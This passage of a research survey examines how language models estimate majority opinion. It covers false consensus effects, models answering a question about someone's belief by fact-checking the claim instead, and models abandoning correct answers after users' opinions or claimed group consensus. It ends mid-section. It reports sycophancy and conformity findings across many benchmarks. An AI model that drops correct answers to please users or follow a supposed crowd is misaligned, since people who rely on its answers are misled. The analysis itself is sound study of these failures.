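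In *People will agree what I think*, Choi, Hong and Kim (2024) ran the same four stories on GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, LLaMA 2 70B and Mixtral 8x7B. One was the supermarket story, and the others were about writing a term paper alone or in a group, paying or contesting a speeding fine, and voting on the space programme. Each model answered as 40 imaginary undergraduates, ten for each combination of two genders and two cultures (Korean and European American).

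The researchers first let the models choose freely, but the choices were too one-sided to compare. GPT-4, for example, chose to write the term paper alone for all 40 characters. So in the main experiment they wrote the choice into the conversation as if the model had already made it, once for each option. They then asked the model what percentage of the character's peers would choose each option.

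The table shows how many points higher the estimate for an option was when the model had supposedly chosen it. The last column gives the gaps among Ross and colleagues' students.

| Story | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus | LLaMA 2 | Mixtral | Students |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Term paper | 0.3 | 20.0 | 11.3 | 0.9 | 21.5 |
| Supermarket | 8.3 | 25.5 | 1.0 | 40.5 | 18.3 |
| Speeding fine | 2.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 9.3 | 20.1 |
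| Space programme | 20.0 | 9.1 | 17.8 | 3.3 | 17.2 |

Each model showed a statistically significant effect in three of the four stories. The average gap was 10.6 points for the models and 19.3 for the students, but the models' gaps varied far more. The significance tests are also weaker evidence than they appear, because the researchers removed the randomness from the models' replies. The 40 characters were therefore 40 slightly different versions of one prompt, not 40 independent respondents.

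In 6 of the 16 combinations of model and story, the assigned choice moved the estimate across 50%, which would change the answer to a majority question. Claude estimated that 60% of students would write the paper alone when its supposed choice was to write alone, and 40% when its supposed choice was the group. GPT-4 gave the same figures in the space story. These round, symmetrical numbers look more like the result of a simple rule, that slightly more than half of people agree with the choice just made, than like estimates of student opinion.

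The experiment did not compare these estimates with what real students would choose, so it shows how far an estimate moved but not which estimate was more accurate.

### The model's view or the text in the prompt?

The main experiment shows that a choice written into the conversation affects the model's estimate. Because the researchers assigned that choice, the experiment does not show that a model's own view has this effect. A second experiment by Choi and colleagues suggests that other text in the prompt can affect the estimate just as much.

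They added a short passage after the assigned choice. It argued for the choice, argued for the other option, or described unicorns on their way to an ice cream party. These were the gaps in the supermarket story, where a negative number means that the estimate for an option was *lower* when the model had supposedly chosen it:

| Added text | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus | LLaMA 2 | Mixtral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
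| None | 8.3 | 25.5 | 1.0 | 40.5 |
| Reasons for the choice | 20.0 | 29.0 | 20.0 | 47.9 |
| Reasons for the other option | −9.5 | −29.5 | −3.3 | −33.0 |
| Unicorns | 19.5 | 27.7 | 37.0 | 40.0 |

Reasons for the other option reversed the effect in all four models. If the estimates had depended mainly on which option the model had supposedly chosen, such reasons might have shrunk the gap but should not have reversed it. A simpler explanation is that the estimate leans towards whichever option the preceding text favours, though this does not explain why the unicorns raised LLaMA 2's gap from 1 point to 37. The results were less consistent in the space story, where reasons for the other option reversed the effect only for LLaMA 2 and removed it for GPT-4 and Claude.

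Asking these models to reason often, though not always, reduced the effect. When GPT-4 had to reason before giving a number, its gap in the space story fell from 20.0 points to 0.3, and Claude's gap in the supermarket story fell from 25.5 to 6.6. But when GPT-4 also had to reconsider its reasoning, its supermarket gap rose from 8.3 to 24.5.

The researchers also checked for a gap when the models chose freely. They could do this in only four of the 16 combinations, because in the others the model made the same choice for every character. In the space story, the gap was 20.0 points for GPT-4 and 20.5 for LLaMA 2. There was almost no gap for Mixtral in the term paper story, where only three of its characters had chosen the group, or for Claude in the speeding story, where its characters had split evenly.

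Choi and colleagues concluded that the effect also appears with free choices. That conclusion is fair for the space story, but the story accounts for only two of the four cases. It is also flawed, because it describes a proposal to revive the space programme and then asks the model to vote for or against a "cutback". With the randomness removed, only the characters' names, genders and cultures could have led a model to choose differently, and those details could also have changed its estimate.

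Neither this study nor the commonsense study isolates the effect of a view that a model holds but has not stated earlier in the chat. Researchers could reuse the 35 models' answers to check, for each statement, whether the models that agreed with it were more likely to predict that most people would agree. Comparing models on the same statement removes the effect of the statement's popularity. A stronger test would be to train one copy of a model to hold the opposite view, then ask both copies the majority question, each in a fresh chat.

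### Evidence from newer models

GPT-5's scores in the commonsense study are the most useful evidence about a more recent model, and they suggest that it separates the two questions better than older models. But GPT-5 still predicted the wrong majority on a fifth of the statements, so the scores don't rule out a false consensus effect.

In *HumanStudy-Bench*, Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026) reran 12 classic experiments, including the 1977 study, on ten models. They scored how closely simulated participants reproduced the human results, so reproducing the false consensus effect counts as a success, although the same behaviour could be an error in a model answering a majority question. Agreement with people was limited and inconsistent across the experiments. Larger models did not reliably do better, and the way the researchers described the participant to the model made a large difference.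 The overall scores average all the experiments, so they don't measure how strong false consensus is in newer models.

*Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026), a 41,904-trial study of classic psychological effects, gives another reason for caution. Some effects appeared only when the prompt named the experiment, and a single sentence describing a persona could remove or reverse an effect. Choi and colleagues gave every character a persona. In the supermarket story, GPT-4's gap was 15.5 points for Korean characters and 1.0 for European American ones, so testing the same model with different characters could have led to a different conclusion.

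### When one's own choice is good evidence

The psychologist Robyn Dawes argued in 1989 that the false consensus effect need not be an error, despite its name. Suppose someone has no idea how many people would sign the supermarket's release and considers every share from 0% to 100% equally likely. That person's own choice is a sample of one. By Bayes' rule, someone who would sign should estimate that two thirds of people would, and someone who would refuse should estimate one third. A gap of 33 points is therefore reasonable for people who know nothing else, and the students' gaps were all smaller.

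People usually know something about others already. If that knowledge is worth as much as *n* observed choices, the reasonable gap is

gap = 1 / (*n* + 1)

Treating all shares as equally likely corresponds to *n* = 2, which gives the 33-point gap. The students' average gap of 19 points corresponds to an *n* of about 4. Someone who had seen 99 other people choose should show a gap of 1 point.

Joachim Krueger and Russell Clement tested this defence in 1994 and found that although using one's own choice as evidence can be rational, people tend to give it too much weight. Their participants gave their own response more weight than another person's, although each is one observation. The bias remained even when participants knew how 20 randomly chosen people had answered.

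Whether the defence works for a model depends on where the model's view comes from. If the view reflects what people commonly write, it is evidence about those people. *ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man* (2025) describes model answers as an echo of mass opinion, and the commonsense study gives this some support. The average model's view matched the majority on 71% of statements, so a model with no other information would do reasonably well by assuming that most people agree with it.

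This helps more with naming the majority than with estimating its size. *ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man* found that models consistently overestimate how common the main opinion is within a group. *The One-Word Census* (2026), which had 105 models choose one answer from many equally valid ones, found that their choices were more concentrated than people's in 18 of 20 categories. In one category, 95% of answers were "oak". Dawes's calculation assumes that the choice comes from a randomly selected person, and a model's choice is not like that person's. Asking several models doesn't solve the problem, because if nearly all give the same answer, a hundred models provide little more evidence than one.

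The defence is weaker when a model has better evidence. A model that has read a poll of 1,000 people should give its own view almost no weight, just as a person should. The defence also fits the assigned choices poorly. The conversation presented each choice as one that a particular student had made, which is some evidence about other students and could justify a modest gap. But Mixtral's gap of 40.5 points in the supermarket story is larger than would be justified even if the model knew nothing else about the students. Defences of this kind also can't explain why a story about unicorns changed the estimates.

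The defence fails most clearly for popular myths. When a model rejects the amnesia myth, it relies on clinical facts that most Americans haven't learned, so its view is almost no evidence of what they believe. If the model treated its own view as a sample of one and knew nothing else, it would estimate that a third of people believe the myth, compared with 83% in the survey.

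## When checking the facts replaces the question about belief

When a model wrongly answers that most Americans don't believe the amnesia myth, it may have based its estimate on its own view. Or it may have made no estimate and only checked whether the claim is true, which Nguyen and Salim call task confusion. Task confusion is almost the reverse of sycophancy, because the model overrides what the user said.

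The evidence for task confusion comes mainly from questions about what one person believes, where the prompt already contains the answer.

### Acknowledging a false belief

*Belief in the Machine* (Suzgun, Gur and colleagues, 2024) introduced a test called KaBLE, short for Knowledge and Belief Language Evaluation. It starts from 1,000 statements on ten subjects, such as history and medicine. Half are true, and the researchers made the other half false by changing key details. Each statement appears in 13 tasks, making 13,000 questions. Some are questions about whether the statement is true. Others are questions about belief, such as "I believe that X. Do I believe that X?", or the same question about someone else, such as Mary. The right answer to these belief questions is always yes.

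The team first tested 15 models, then 24 for the version that *Nature Machine Intelligence* published in November 2025. The table shows how many percentage points more accurate the 24 models were on true statements than on false ones. The figures come from the publisher's summary, Nature Asia's *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025). "Newer" means GPT-4o (May 2024) and later models.

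| Question | Newer models | Older models |
|---|---|---|
| Is X true? | −0.4 | 13.3 |
| I believe that X. Do I believe that X? | 34.3 | 38.6 |
| Mary believes that X. Does Mary believe that X? | 1.6 | 15.5 |

The newer models judged whether statements were true with about 91% accuracy, for both true and false statements. Yet when a user stated a false belief, they confirmed that the user held it only 62.6% of the time, compared with 95% when the false belief was someone else's, according to Dolan (2025), in *Scientists just uncovered a major limitation in how AI models understand truth*. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.2% on users' true beliefs to 64.4% on their false ones. DeepSeek R1's fell from over 90% to 14.4%, even though it reasons at length before it answers.

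Press accounts of these results can mislead. Nature Asia describes newer models as "34.3% less likely" to acknowledge a false belief, which sounds like a relative difference. The corresponding figures for older models, 38.6 and 15.5, match the results in *Belief in the Machine* only as differences in percentage points, so the 34.3 is almost certainly in points too. Scimex's *Large language models still struggle to tell fact from opinion* reverses the finding by reporting that models failed to *correct* false beliefs. The models corrected the user when they should have acknowledged that the user held the belief.

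One objection to the test is that people don't normally ask whether they believe something they have just said they believe. A model might reasonably guess that the user means "Am I right to believe this?" The question about Mary is just as odd but harder to read as a request for a fact-check, which may be why models handle it better. If so, part of the first-person gap comes from models charitably misreading a strange question.

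The same objection applies more strongly to another KaBLE task, in which the user asks "Do I *really* believe that X?" Adding "really" cut Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy on false beliefs from 94.2% to 63.6%. But the word raises doubt about whether the user is sincere, which a model can't resolve from one sentence, so some of the answers marked wrong are defensible.

### Changing the verb

KaBLE's belief tasks used only the verb "believe". Nguyen and Salim tried 18 expressions in its first-person task, from "I suppose that X" to "I read online that X". They tested ten open-weight models, with 3 to 70 billion parameters, on all 1,000 statements with each expression. The models could write some reasoning before they had to choose "Yes", "No" or "Undeterminable".

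Averaged over the ten models, the gap between true and false statements was 28 points for "believe". It was largest for "vaguely remember" (50 points) and "am certain" (49). For "seriously doubt" it was −14 points, so models were better at confirming the user's doubt when the claim was false.

We would expect that reversal if models judge whether the user is right. Someone who doubts a false claim is right, so the model answers yes, while someone who doubts a true claim is wrong, so it answers no. A general reluctance to say yes about false statements would not produce this pattern.

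The result for "vaguely remember" is harder to interpret. In ordinary English, saying that someone remembers something implies that it is true, so a model that denies that the user remembers a false claim may be applying the usual meaning of the word. That explanation doesn't work for "am certain", since people are often certain of things that are false.

Nguyen and Salim also varied how confident users said they were, from 0% to 100% in steps of 20 points. Up to 80% confidence, the five largest models scored at least 73% on both true and false claims. At 100%, their accuracy on false claims fell by 18 to 48 points, depending on the model, but changed by less than 5 points on true ones. A plausible explanation is that the models are most likely to correct users who are completely sure of a falsehood.

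Accuracy differs widely between models, which the averages don't show. The table gives accuracy with the verb "believe" for eight of the ten models, in per cent. The last column shows the results when the researchers told the models not to check facts.

| Model | True claims | False claims | False claims, checking forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 41 | 25 | 66 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86 | 51 | 92 |
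| Llama 3.3 70B | 100 | 93 | 100 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 96 | 79 | 97 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 100 | 97 | 100 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 92 | 35 | 87 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 99 | 85 | 100 |
| Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B | 94 | 33 | 96 |

The largest Llama and Gemma models had almost no problem with "believe", while three of the four Qwen models account for nearly two thirds of the total gap. Size alone doesn't explain this, because Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B did much worse than the 27B version, though the 35B model uses only about 3 billion of its parameters at a time. Every model still showed a gap when "Yes" was second or third in the list of options, so position bias isn't the cause either.

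### Does checking the facts cause the errors?

To see how the models reached their answers, Nguyen and Salim had another model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, classify 9,000 pieces of reasoning by their main strategy. They also labelled 200 by hand, and their labels closely matched DeepSeek's on which ones were fact-checks. The models checked whether the claim was true in 42.9% of cases. In most of the others, they worked through the grammar of the sentence or noted that the question repeated the user's words.

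On false claims, answers that followed a fact-check were right 25.1% of the time, compared with 75.8% for the rest. In one example, a user supposes that Pope Urban III called the First Crusade to recover the Holy Land from Buddhist rule. Gemma 3 12B began by restating the task as deciding "if the statement within it is true". It then correctly pointed out that the pope was Urban II and the rulers were Muslim, and answered no, although the question was about belief.

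These two percentages don't prove that fact-checking causes the errors, because some prompts that invite a fact-check might also be harder for another reason. The researchers therefore added one of three instructions to the same prompts, telling the model that it must check facts before answering, that it may or may not do so, or that checking facts is not its job. The table gives the ten models' average accuracy on false claims, in per cent.

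| Expression | No instruction | Must check | May check | Must not check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| believe, think, suppose, am certain | 48.3 | 37.2 | 56.8 | 80.7 |
| vaguely remember | 33.4 | 25.0 | 39.3 | 62.0 |
| am 80% confident | 57.0 | 36.0 | 59.1 | 81.5 |
| seriously doubt | 69.1 | 61.2 | 72.0 | 80.6 |

This is much better evidence of a causal role, since the prompts differed only in the instruction. It also shows that the models were mostly capable of the task, because a model that can't tell a belief from a fact wouldn't improve by 32 points after reading one sentence.

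Some of the improvement may not come from stopping the fact-check, because all three instructions also remind the model that the question is about the user's stated belief. The "may check" instruction neither requires nor forbids checking, yet it raised accuracy on the four positive verbs by 8.5 points, so the reminder alone probably accounts for some of the gain. Changing "may" to "must not" added another 24 points.

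Forbidding fact-checks also raised accuracy on true claims for those verbs, from 86.2% to 94.5%. The accuracy gap between true and false claims still shrank, from about 38 points to 14. Some models may not have followed the instruction, and the smallest ones made many errors even on true claims, which suggests that they had trouble with the task itself.

Models scored lower when they were required to fact-check the claim, which shows that they often based their answer on the result of the check instead of on what the user believes. The requirement should not have lowered scores, because a competent reader could find that the claim is false and still answer that the user believes it.

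### Turning down attention to the claim

Nguyen and Salim also looked for the error inside the models. A language model uses a mechanism called *attention* to decide how much each earlier token influences the next step. Each earlier token *j* gets a score *s*, and the model converts the scores into weights that add up to 1:

weight of token *j* = exp(*s*ⱼ) / Σₖ exp(*s*ₖ)

For each prompt with a false claim, the researchers measured what share of the model's attention at the end of the prompt fell on the claim. In all ten models the share was higher when the model answered wrongly, though in Llama 3.2 3B the difference was negligible. In Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B, the claim got 7.1% of the attention before wrong answers and 3.8% before right ones. Longer claims take up more attention, but the difference remained significant in nine models after the researchers controlled for length.

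They then intervened directly by adding a negative number α to the score *s* of every token in the claim while the model was writing its answer. This multiplies exp(*s*) by exp(α), so with α = −2, a claim token keeps about 14% of its previous weight relative to other tokens. For each model, they chose the best of four values of α on 50 questions and tested it on 450 others for each type of claim.

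Weakening the claim might simply make a model say yes more often, which would look like success because yes is always the right answer to the belief questions. As a control, the researchers made the same change to truth questions, where a bias towards yes would lower accuracy on false claims.

The intervention worked in Llama 3.1 8B, raising its accuracy at confirming false beliefs from 59% to 71%, while its accuracy at recognising the same kind of claim as false fell only from 83% to 80%. In eight other models, accuracy at confirming beliefs changed by about one percentage point or less, and in Llama 3.2 3B it fell by 2.4 points.

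Some of those models had little room to improve, such as Llama 3.3 70B, which was already at 97.4%. But Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B was at 64.7% and didn't improve either. One possible reason is that the intervention blocks only the direct route from the claim to the answer. By the time the model starts writing, the tokens after the claim already contain information about it. High attention to the claim could also be a by-product of fact-checking in most models, rather than its cause. For now, a one-sentence instruction works far better, and it needs no access to the model's internals.

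### From one person's belief to most people's

A majority question is about other people, so the third-person results are the best guide to whether task confusion affects it. They are fairly reassuring for newer models, which lose only 1.6 points when Mary's belief is false. This suggests that they can usually separate whether a claim is true from whether someone else believes it. Relying on the first-person results would greatly overstate the problem. Older models are more concerning, with a gap of 15.5 points.

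But unlike Mary's belief, what most people believe usually isn't in the prompt, so the model must recall a survey or make an estimate, and knowledge of the truth can interfere at that stage too. *ZenGen* (2026), which tests how well models understand other people's minds, distinguishes *belief-reality confusion*, which is taking the fact itself to be what someone believes, from the *curse of knowledge*, which is assuming that others know what one knows oneself.

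On the amnesia question, either error can produce the same wrong "no". A model may misunderstand the task and never consider the public, or it may have the curse of knowledge and assume that most people have read the clinical evidence. Telling a model not to check facts might help with the first error but probably not the second, because correcting the second requires better information about people.

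The curse of knowledge is easy to find when models imitate people who know less than they do. In *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough* (2026), models were told to answer questions as a typical 10- or 11-year-old and reminded that such pupils make mistakes. Real pupils got 69% right, while the models were nearly perfect, and more capable models imitated the pupils less well. *KnowledgeGain* (2026) found a similar gap with adult readers of science news. People answered 35.2% of the questions correctly, while a model answered 91.6% correctly as itself and 90.2% when imitating various people. Its score fell to 39.1% only after researchers redesigned the simulation, including by limiting what the simulated reader remembered and adding an "I don't know" option. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) reports a similar bias in models that imitate specific real people.

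These are truth questions that a model answers in character, though, and role-play is a poor test of how well a model can estimate public opinion. In *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025), 21 models couldn't convincingly play weaker students, but their direct judgements of a question's difficulty matched real students' difficulties better than the models' own mistakes did. A model that can't play someone who believes a myth may therefore still correctly identify the myth as common. Role-play doesn't always fail completely, either. In *Overstating Attitudes, Ignoring Networks* (2026), simulated people's belief in misinformation correlated moderately with real survey answers. This is only modest reassurance for majority questions, because a correlation can be decent even if every estimate is too low.

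There is also some evidence that models store information about what people believe separately from information about what is true. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) used *probes*, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity. The direction of a probe for what people in a past era believed was almost at right angles to that of a probe for truth. Unrelated directions in a space with so many dimensions are usually close to right angles anyway, so the result mainly rules out that the belief probe was just detecting truth. It doesn't show that a model uses the right signal when someone asks about present-day opinion.

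The word "think" could also push the answer the other way. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026) tested 41 open-weight models on stories in which an object moves and a character may or may not know about it. When the text described what the character "thinks", both models and people leaned towards attributing an incorrect belief to the character. One explanation is that "John thinks it's in the box" weakly suggests that it isn't. Similarly, "What do most people think causes amnesia?" might nudge a model towards a myth, even on topics where most people are right.

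### Testing "most people believe"

No published test seems to use KaBLE's format with "Most people believe that X. Do most people believe that X?" The closest is Nguyen and colleagues' study, where models gave different answers to the own-view and majority questions only about 10% of the time. Task confusion could be one reason that figure is so low, but the study wasn't designed to detect it.

Simply swapping "most people" into KaBLE wouldn't work. "I believe that X" is normally enough to justify a yes because people have authority over their own beliefs, but they don't have that authority over everyone else's. KaBLE's false statements add to the problem because they are altered facts, not popular myths. Hardly anyone believes that the Holy Land was under Buddhist rule in 1095. If a user claims that most people do, the model *should* disagree, and its "no" would look the same as task confusion.

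A better test would ask whether most Americans believe a real myth, such as the one about amnesia, using one prompt that includes the survey result and one that leaves it out. Answering "no" when the result is included would be strong evidence of task confusion, since the model wouldn't need to estimate anything. A model that answers "yes" with the survey result and "no" without it understands the question but underestimates the myth's popularity.

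Adding the instruction not to check facts would help confirm the diagnosis if it were included in both versions. The instruction should fix the errors of a model that confuses the tasks but make little difference to one with the curse of knowledge. The test would also need some unpopular claims, since a model that always answers yes would otherwise get a perfect score.

### Reporting a belief and correcting it

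Fact-checking is usually a good habit. Someone who tells a model that antibiotics cure colds may be about to take some, and replying only "Yes, you believe that" would not help them. Someone who asks whether *most people* believe it may take a yes as a sign that it is true. There is also evidence that correction works, including *Just the Facts* (2026), which studies how conversations with an AI reduce people's belief in conspiracy theories. In conversations about false or mostly false beliefs, the AI made about 28 claims on average, 40% of which were specific claims about evidence.

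Nguyen and Salim acknowledge that someone could use their instruction to suppress legitimate corrections. This risk is a good reason not to make the instruction a permanent setting in a general assistant. It matters less for a researcher who is collecting estimates of public opinion and already knows which claims are false.

Automatically correcting users' beliefs also causes problems. In Stanford's *Why AI still struggles to tell fact from belief* (2025), James Zou, the senior researcher behind KaBLE, describes a user who believes that people use only 10% of their brains and asks ChatGPT what fraction they believe is in use. ChatGPT explains that this is a myth instead of acknowledging the belief. A tutor needs to identify a student's misconception before explaining what is wrong with it. A model that assumes it should correct users would also sometimes be wrong, because their beliefs may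 not be false. In *Just the Facts*, about a quarter of participants held conspiracy beliefs that an AI fact-checker rated as partly true or plausible.

Reporting and correcting conflict only if the answer has room for just one of them. Carlos Carrasco-Farré of Toulouse Business School, in Science Media Centre Spain's *The language models used by tools such as ChatGPT fail to identify users' erroneous beliefs*, recommends registering the person's belief first and then checking the fact. The same order suits a majority question. Asked whether most American adults think people with amnesia forget their own names, a model could answer:

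> Yes, 83% agreed in a survey published in 2011. But it's a myth. People with amnesia usually know who they are and have trouble forming new memories.

If the user had asked whether the claim is true, a good answer could give the same facts in a different order, starting with the one the user asked about: "No, although most American adults think so."

The models in Nguyen and Salim's experiment could write before choosing, so they could have pointed out that a claim was false and still chosen "Yes". The multiple-choice format therefore doesn't excuse their errors. In open conversation, a model might answer a majority question with "No, that's a myth", which could mean that most people don't believe the claim, or only that the claim is false. A program that looks for "yes" or "no" would count the reply as an estimate of public opinion in both cases. A researcher can avoid this by asking for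 separate answers about what most people believe and whether they are right.

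## How loaded wording and stated opinions change the answer

A model can understand a question and still change its answer because the prompt contains a hint. The hint may be the user's opinion, a remark that most people believe something, or the choice to ask about a statement instead of its opposite. None of these changes what the user is asking. A good answer may still change a little, because a hint can contain information, but how much it should change depends on whether the question is about truth or popularity.

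Nearly all the experiments on loaded wording measured answers to truth questions or own-view questions. What they imply for majority questions is an inference.

### When the user states an opinion

The most detailed test of stated opinions used truth questions. Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein (2026), in *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy*, asked 14 open-weight models 42,608 factual questions with short answers. Each model answered every question without a hint, then again after the user suggested the right answer or a wrong one. The suggestion came in 21 forms, from "I am very sure that the answer is X" to "ChatGPT said the answer is X".

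The researchers graded each question's difficulty by how many of three other models could answer it. The table shows how often the 14 models changed their answers, as a percentage averaged over nine topics.

| Difficulty | Right answer lost after a wrong suggestion | Wrong answer fixed after a right suggestion | Wrong answer fixed despite a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardest (no model knew) | 43.8 | 45.7 | 4.6 |
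| One model knew | 35.0 | 59.1 | 10.8 |
| Two models knew | 24.7 | 61.5 | 15.7 |
| Easiest (all three knew) | 12.2 | 60.8 | 21.1 |

Across all difficulty levels, the models lost 19.5% of their right answers after a wrong suggestion. Not all of this is sycophancy, since they also lost 4.5% of their right answers when the user had suggested the *right* one, which looks more like instability. Some of the "wrong" suggestions were defensible. Asked what sort of creature a water moccasin is, the models changed 84% of their right answers, and Seo and colleagues note that the wrong suggestion sometimes names a broader or narrower category, such as "reptile" for a snake.

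Larger models kept their correct answers more often, although most of the improvement came between 1 and 10 billion parameters. They were no better than smaller models at correcting their own mistakes without help.

The effect of a suggestion depended most on how sure the user sounded, whose opinion it was, and whether the user presented it as shared with the model. "I am not very sure" was the least persuasive form, whether the suggestion was right or wrong. Claims of expertise made little difference, with accuracy varying by at most 0.02 between an expert and a self-declared non-expert. "Social pressure" also made little difference. In this study, the term refers to remarks such as "Do not let me down with a wrong answer", not to what other people believe.

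The strongest form was "We think the answer is X. What do we think the answer is?" When X was wrong, it cut average accuracy from 0.57 to 0.28, while the next strongest, an unnamed expert's opinion, cut it by 0.16. But taken literally, this form asks what "we" think, which the prompt has already stated, so a model that replies "X" has arguably answered correctly. Seo and colleagues acknowledge that the wording may change the task. On the easiest questions, the models still gave the true answer 57% of the time. The result is weak evidence about sycophancy, but it shows how changing "you" to "we" can turn a question about truth into something close to a question about a group's opinion.

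The best evidence on popular myths is Koopman and Zuccon's psychology study, which also used truth questions. With no opinion in the prompt, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 4 endorsed 8% of the 50 myths, Llama 3.3 70B endorsed 22% and GPT-4o 24%. The two human comparison figures were 51% and 63%. Endorsement was generally lowest when the user was "very sceptical" of the myth and highest when the user "truly" believed it.

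Those prompts are also ambiguous. The models had to label "the following statement" as true or not, and the statement now began with "I truly believe", so a literal reader could answer "True" just because the user believes it. But this reading can't explain the whole pattern, because it would also produce more "True" answers when the user was sceptical, and there were fewer.

A longer hint had a large effect. Koopman and Zuccon had a model write a short passage defending each myth and included it in the prompt. Endorsement rose to 65% for Llama 3.3, 51% for Gemini and 41% for GPT-4o, but fell from 8% to 4% for Llama 4. When the passage instead explained why the claim was a myth, endorsement fell to zero for every model except GPT-4o, where it was 8%. The models could evidently argue against each myth, but many agreed with whichever argument the prompt contained.

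The most useful finding for majority questions is that models followed the user most on questions that were hard for them. If the same is true of estimates of public opinion, a user's remark will have the most influence where a model has little information about the population, or where opinion is so evenly divided that a small change moves the estimate across 50%. The experiment in which researchers assigned a model's choice also suggests this, since a few lines of argument in the prompt could reverse which option the model picked as more popular.

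### The same wrong answer in five forms

Newer commercial models are also easy to sway. In *Talked Out of the Truth* (Islam, Okuyama and colleagues, 2026), five models answered factual questions about images, such as what time a clock shows or what a pathology slide contains. The researchers kept the questions a model had answered correctly, then added the same kind of wrong answer in five forms: a bare statement, the user's belief, the user's firm conviction, an appeal to authority and an appeal to social consensus. The table gives the percentage of answers that changed to the added wrong answer.

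| Model | Bare statement | Belief | Conviction | Authority | Consensus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 79 | 30 | 18 | 51 | 39 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60 | 36 | 14 | 52 | 38 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 31 | 12 | 10 | 18 | 15 |
| Mistral Small 4 | 67 | 44 | 53 | 65 | 69 |
| Grok 4.2 Reasoning | 53 | 29 | 25 | 39 | 39 |
| Average | 58 | 30 | 24 | 45 | 40 |

In all five models, an asserted consensus changed more answers than the user's own belief did. When the user objected only after the model had answered, consensus overtook authority on average, 41% to 35%.

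Surprisingly, the bare statement affected the answer more than any appeal to a person or group in every model but one. Perhaps models treat a plain assertion as a fact supplied with the question, whereas "I believe" marks it as something that could be wrong. *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models* (2026) offers a less social explanation, that a sentence in the prompt changes the probability of the model's answer whether the sentence is true or false. On World Values Survey questions that asked for the models' own views, their stance was least consistent when the sentence in the prompt opposed their usual answer. If this effect of added sentences is the main mechanism, part of what researchers call sycophancy has little to do with pleasing the user.

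The ranking of forms differs between studies. Conviction was the weakest form for four of the five models here, but Seo and colleagues found that confident users were more persuasive than unsure ones. Islam and colleagues also tested three paraphrases of each form. Changing the form made about twice as much difference as paraphrasing it, but the order of the weaker forms depended on the exact wording. Experiments cited by *SWAY* (2026) more consistently found that models are more sycophantic when users make statements than when they ask questions.

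### When the prompt claims a consensus

An appeal to the majority is often called a *bandwagon* appeal. *BAIT* (2026), a test of whether models can find biased wording in news, distinguishes it from citing a poll. "Millions of parents have already switched" is a bandwagon appeal if it implies that the reader should switch too. Reporting that 60% of 1,000 surveyed parents preferred a product, with a note on the sample's limits, is not a bandwagon appeal. The poll would be proper evidence for a question about what most people believe, while the vague appeal would be much weaker evidence.

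Ye, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Justice or Prejudice?*, tested how bandwagon appeals affected six models' judgements of which of two answers was better. They added a line such as "90% believe that R1 is better", where R1 was one of the answers, and counted how often the verdict changed. They also repeated the comparison without the line, because verdicts sometimes change anyway. The test measured the models' own judgements, not their estimates of what people prefer.

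On average, the models changed 31% of their verdicts with the claim and 10% without it. Claude 3.5 was the most affected (39% with the claim, 8.5% without) and GPT-4o the least (21% and 7.5%). The models date from 2024, and the figures count every change, whether or not it was towards the crowd's supposed favourite.

Changing the stated percentage made little difference. A model that treated the claim as evidence should normally have given more weight to a near-unanimous preference than to a narrow one, so the models were probably responding to which option the claim favoured rather than weighing it. However, when asked to look for bandwagon appeals in a separate check, GPT-4 Turbo identified all of them and Claude 3.5 identified 92%.

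Other researchers show the model a group's answers instead of describing them. This follows Solomon Asch's experiments of the 1950s, in which people judged the length of lines after actors had unanimously given a wrong answer. In *Do as We Do, Not as You Think*, Weng, Chen and Wang (2025) built a test called BenchForm from 3,299 multiple-choice reasoning questions. Eleven models answered alone, then again after six other agents had all given the same wrong answer. The largest model in each series changed between 10% (Llama 3.1 405B) and 40% (Gemma 2 27B) of its correct answers after seeing the group's. GPT-4o changed 24%. Some small models changed far more, including Qwen2 7B at 95%.

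These results are for truth questions on 2024 models, and the measure includes some ordinary instability in the models' answers. Llama 3 70B lost 14.7% of its right answers, but its overall accuracy changed by only 2.2 points, so it probably also changed a good number of wrong answers to right ones. Following a mistaken group would not explain those corrections.

Another condition shows that models don't simply copy the group. In it, the other agents answered wrongly in earlier rounds and then correctly in the last one. The five largest models lost 47% of their right answers on average, twice the 23.5% they lost when the group was wrong and there were no earlier rounds. Repeated mistakes are a good reason to distrust a group, but not to abandon a right answer because the group now agrees with it.

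A consensus can also correct a model. *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (Qu, Fu and Hu, 2026) compared how often peers misled and corrected models on 2,500 truth questions, 500 of them from TruthfulQA. Four small models from 2024 answered alone and then saw answers from six simulated peers. When the peers were split, the models abandoned 15.6% of their right answers and corrected 32.7% of their wrong ones. The models abandoned 62.9% of their right answers when the peers were unanimously wrong, but corrected only 51.5% of their wrong answers when the peers were unanimously right.

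The title's conclusion is probably too strong. As Qu and colleagues point out, the questions a model gets wrong are likely to be harder, which limits how much its peers can help. The comparison is also uneven because the right answer was already the most common one in the split group, where three of the six peers gave it and the other three each gave a different wrong answer. Unanimity therefore raised support for the right answer from three peers to six, but for a wrong answer from at most one peer to six. Models also differed widely, which the averages don't show. Unanimously wrong peers overturned 95.5% of Qwen2.5 7B's right answers and 18.4% of Gemma 2 9B's.

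The newest conformity test suggests which answers are vulnerable to group pressure. In *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*, Rajasekaran and Vasileiou (2026) asked six frontier models, including GPT-6-sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon, to fill a blank in each of ten sentences with the most appropriate word. This is closer to asking for a model's own view than to asking what is true or what most people believe. Each model first filled the blank freely 100 times, which showed the words it favoured. It then chose between pairs of words, with and without a note that the other participants had all picked the one it favoured less.

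With ten invented participants, the share of answers going to the group's word rose by these amounts when the alternative was the model's favourite word:
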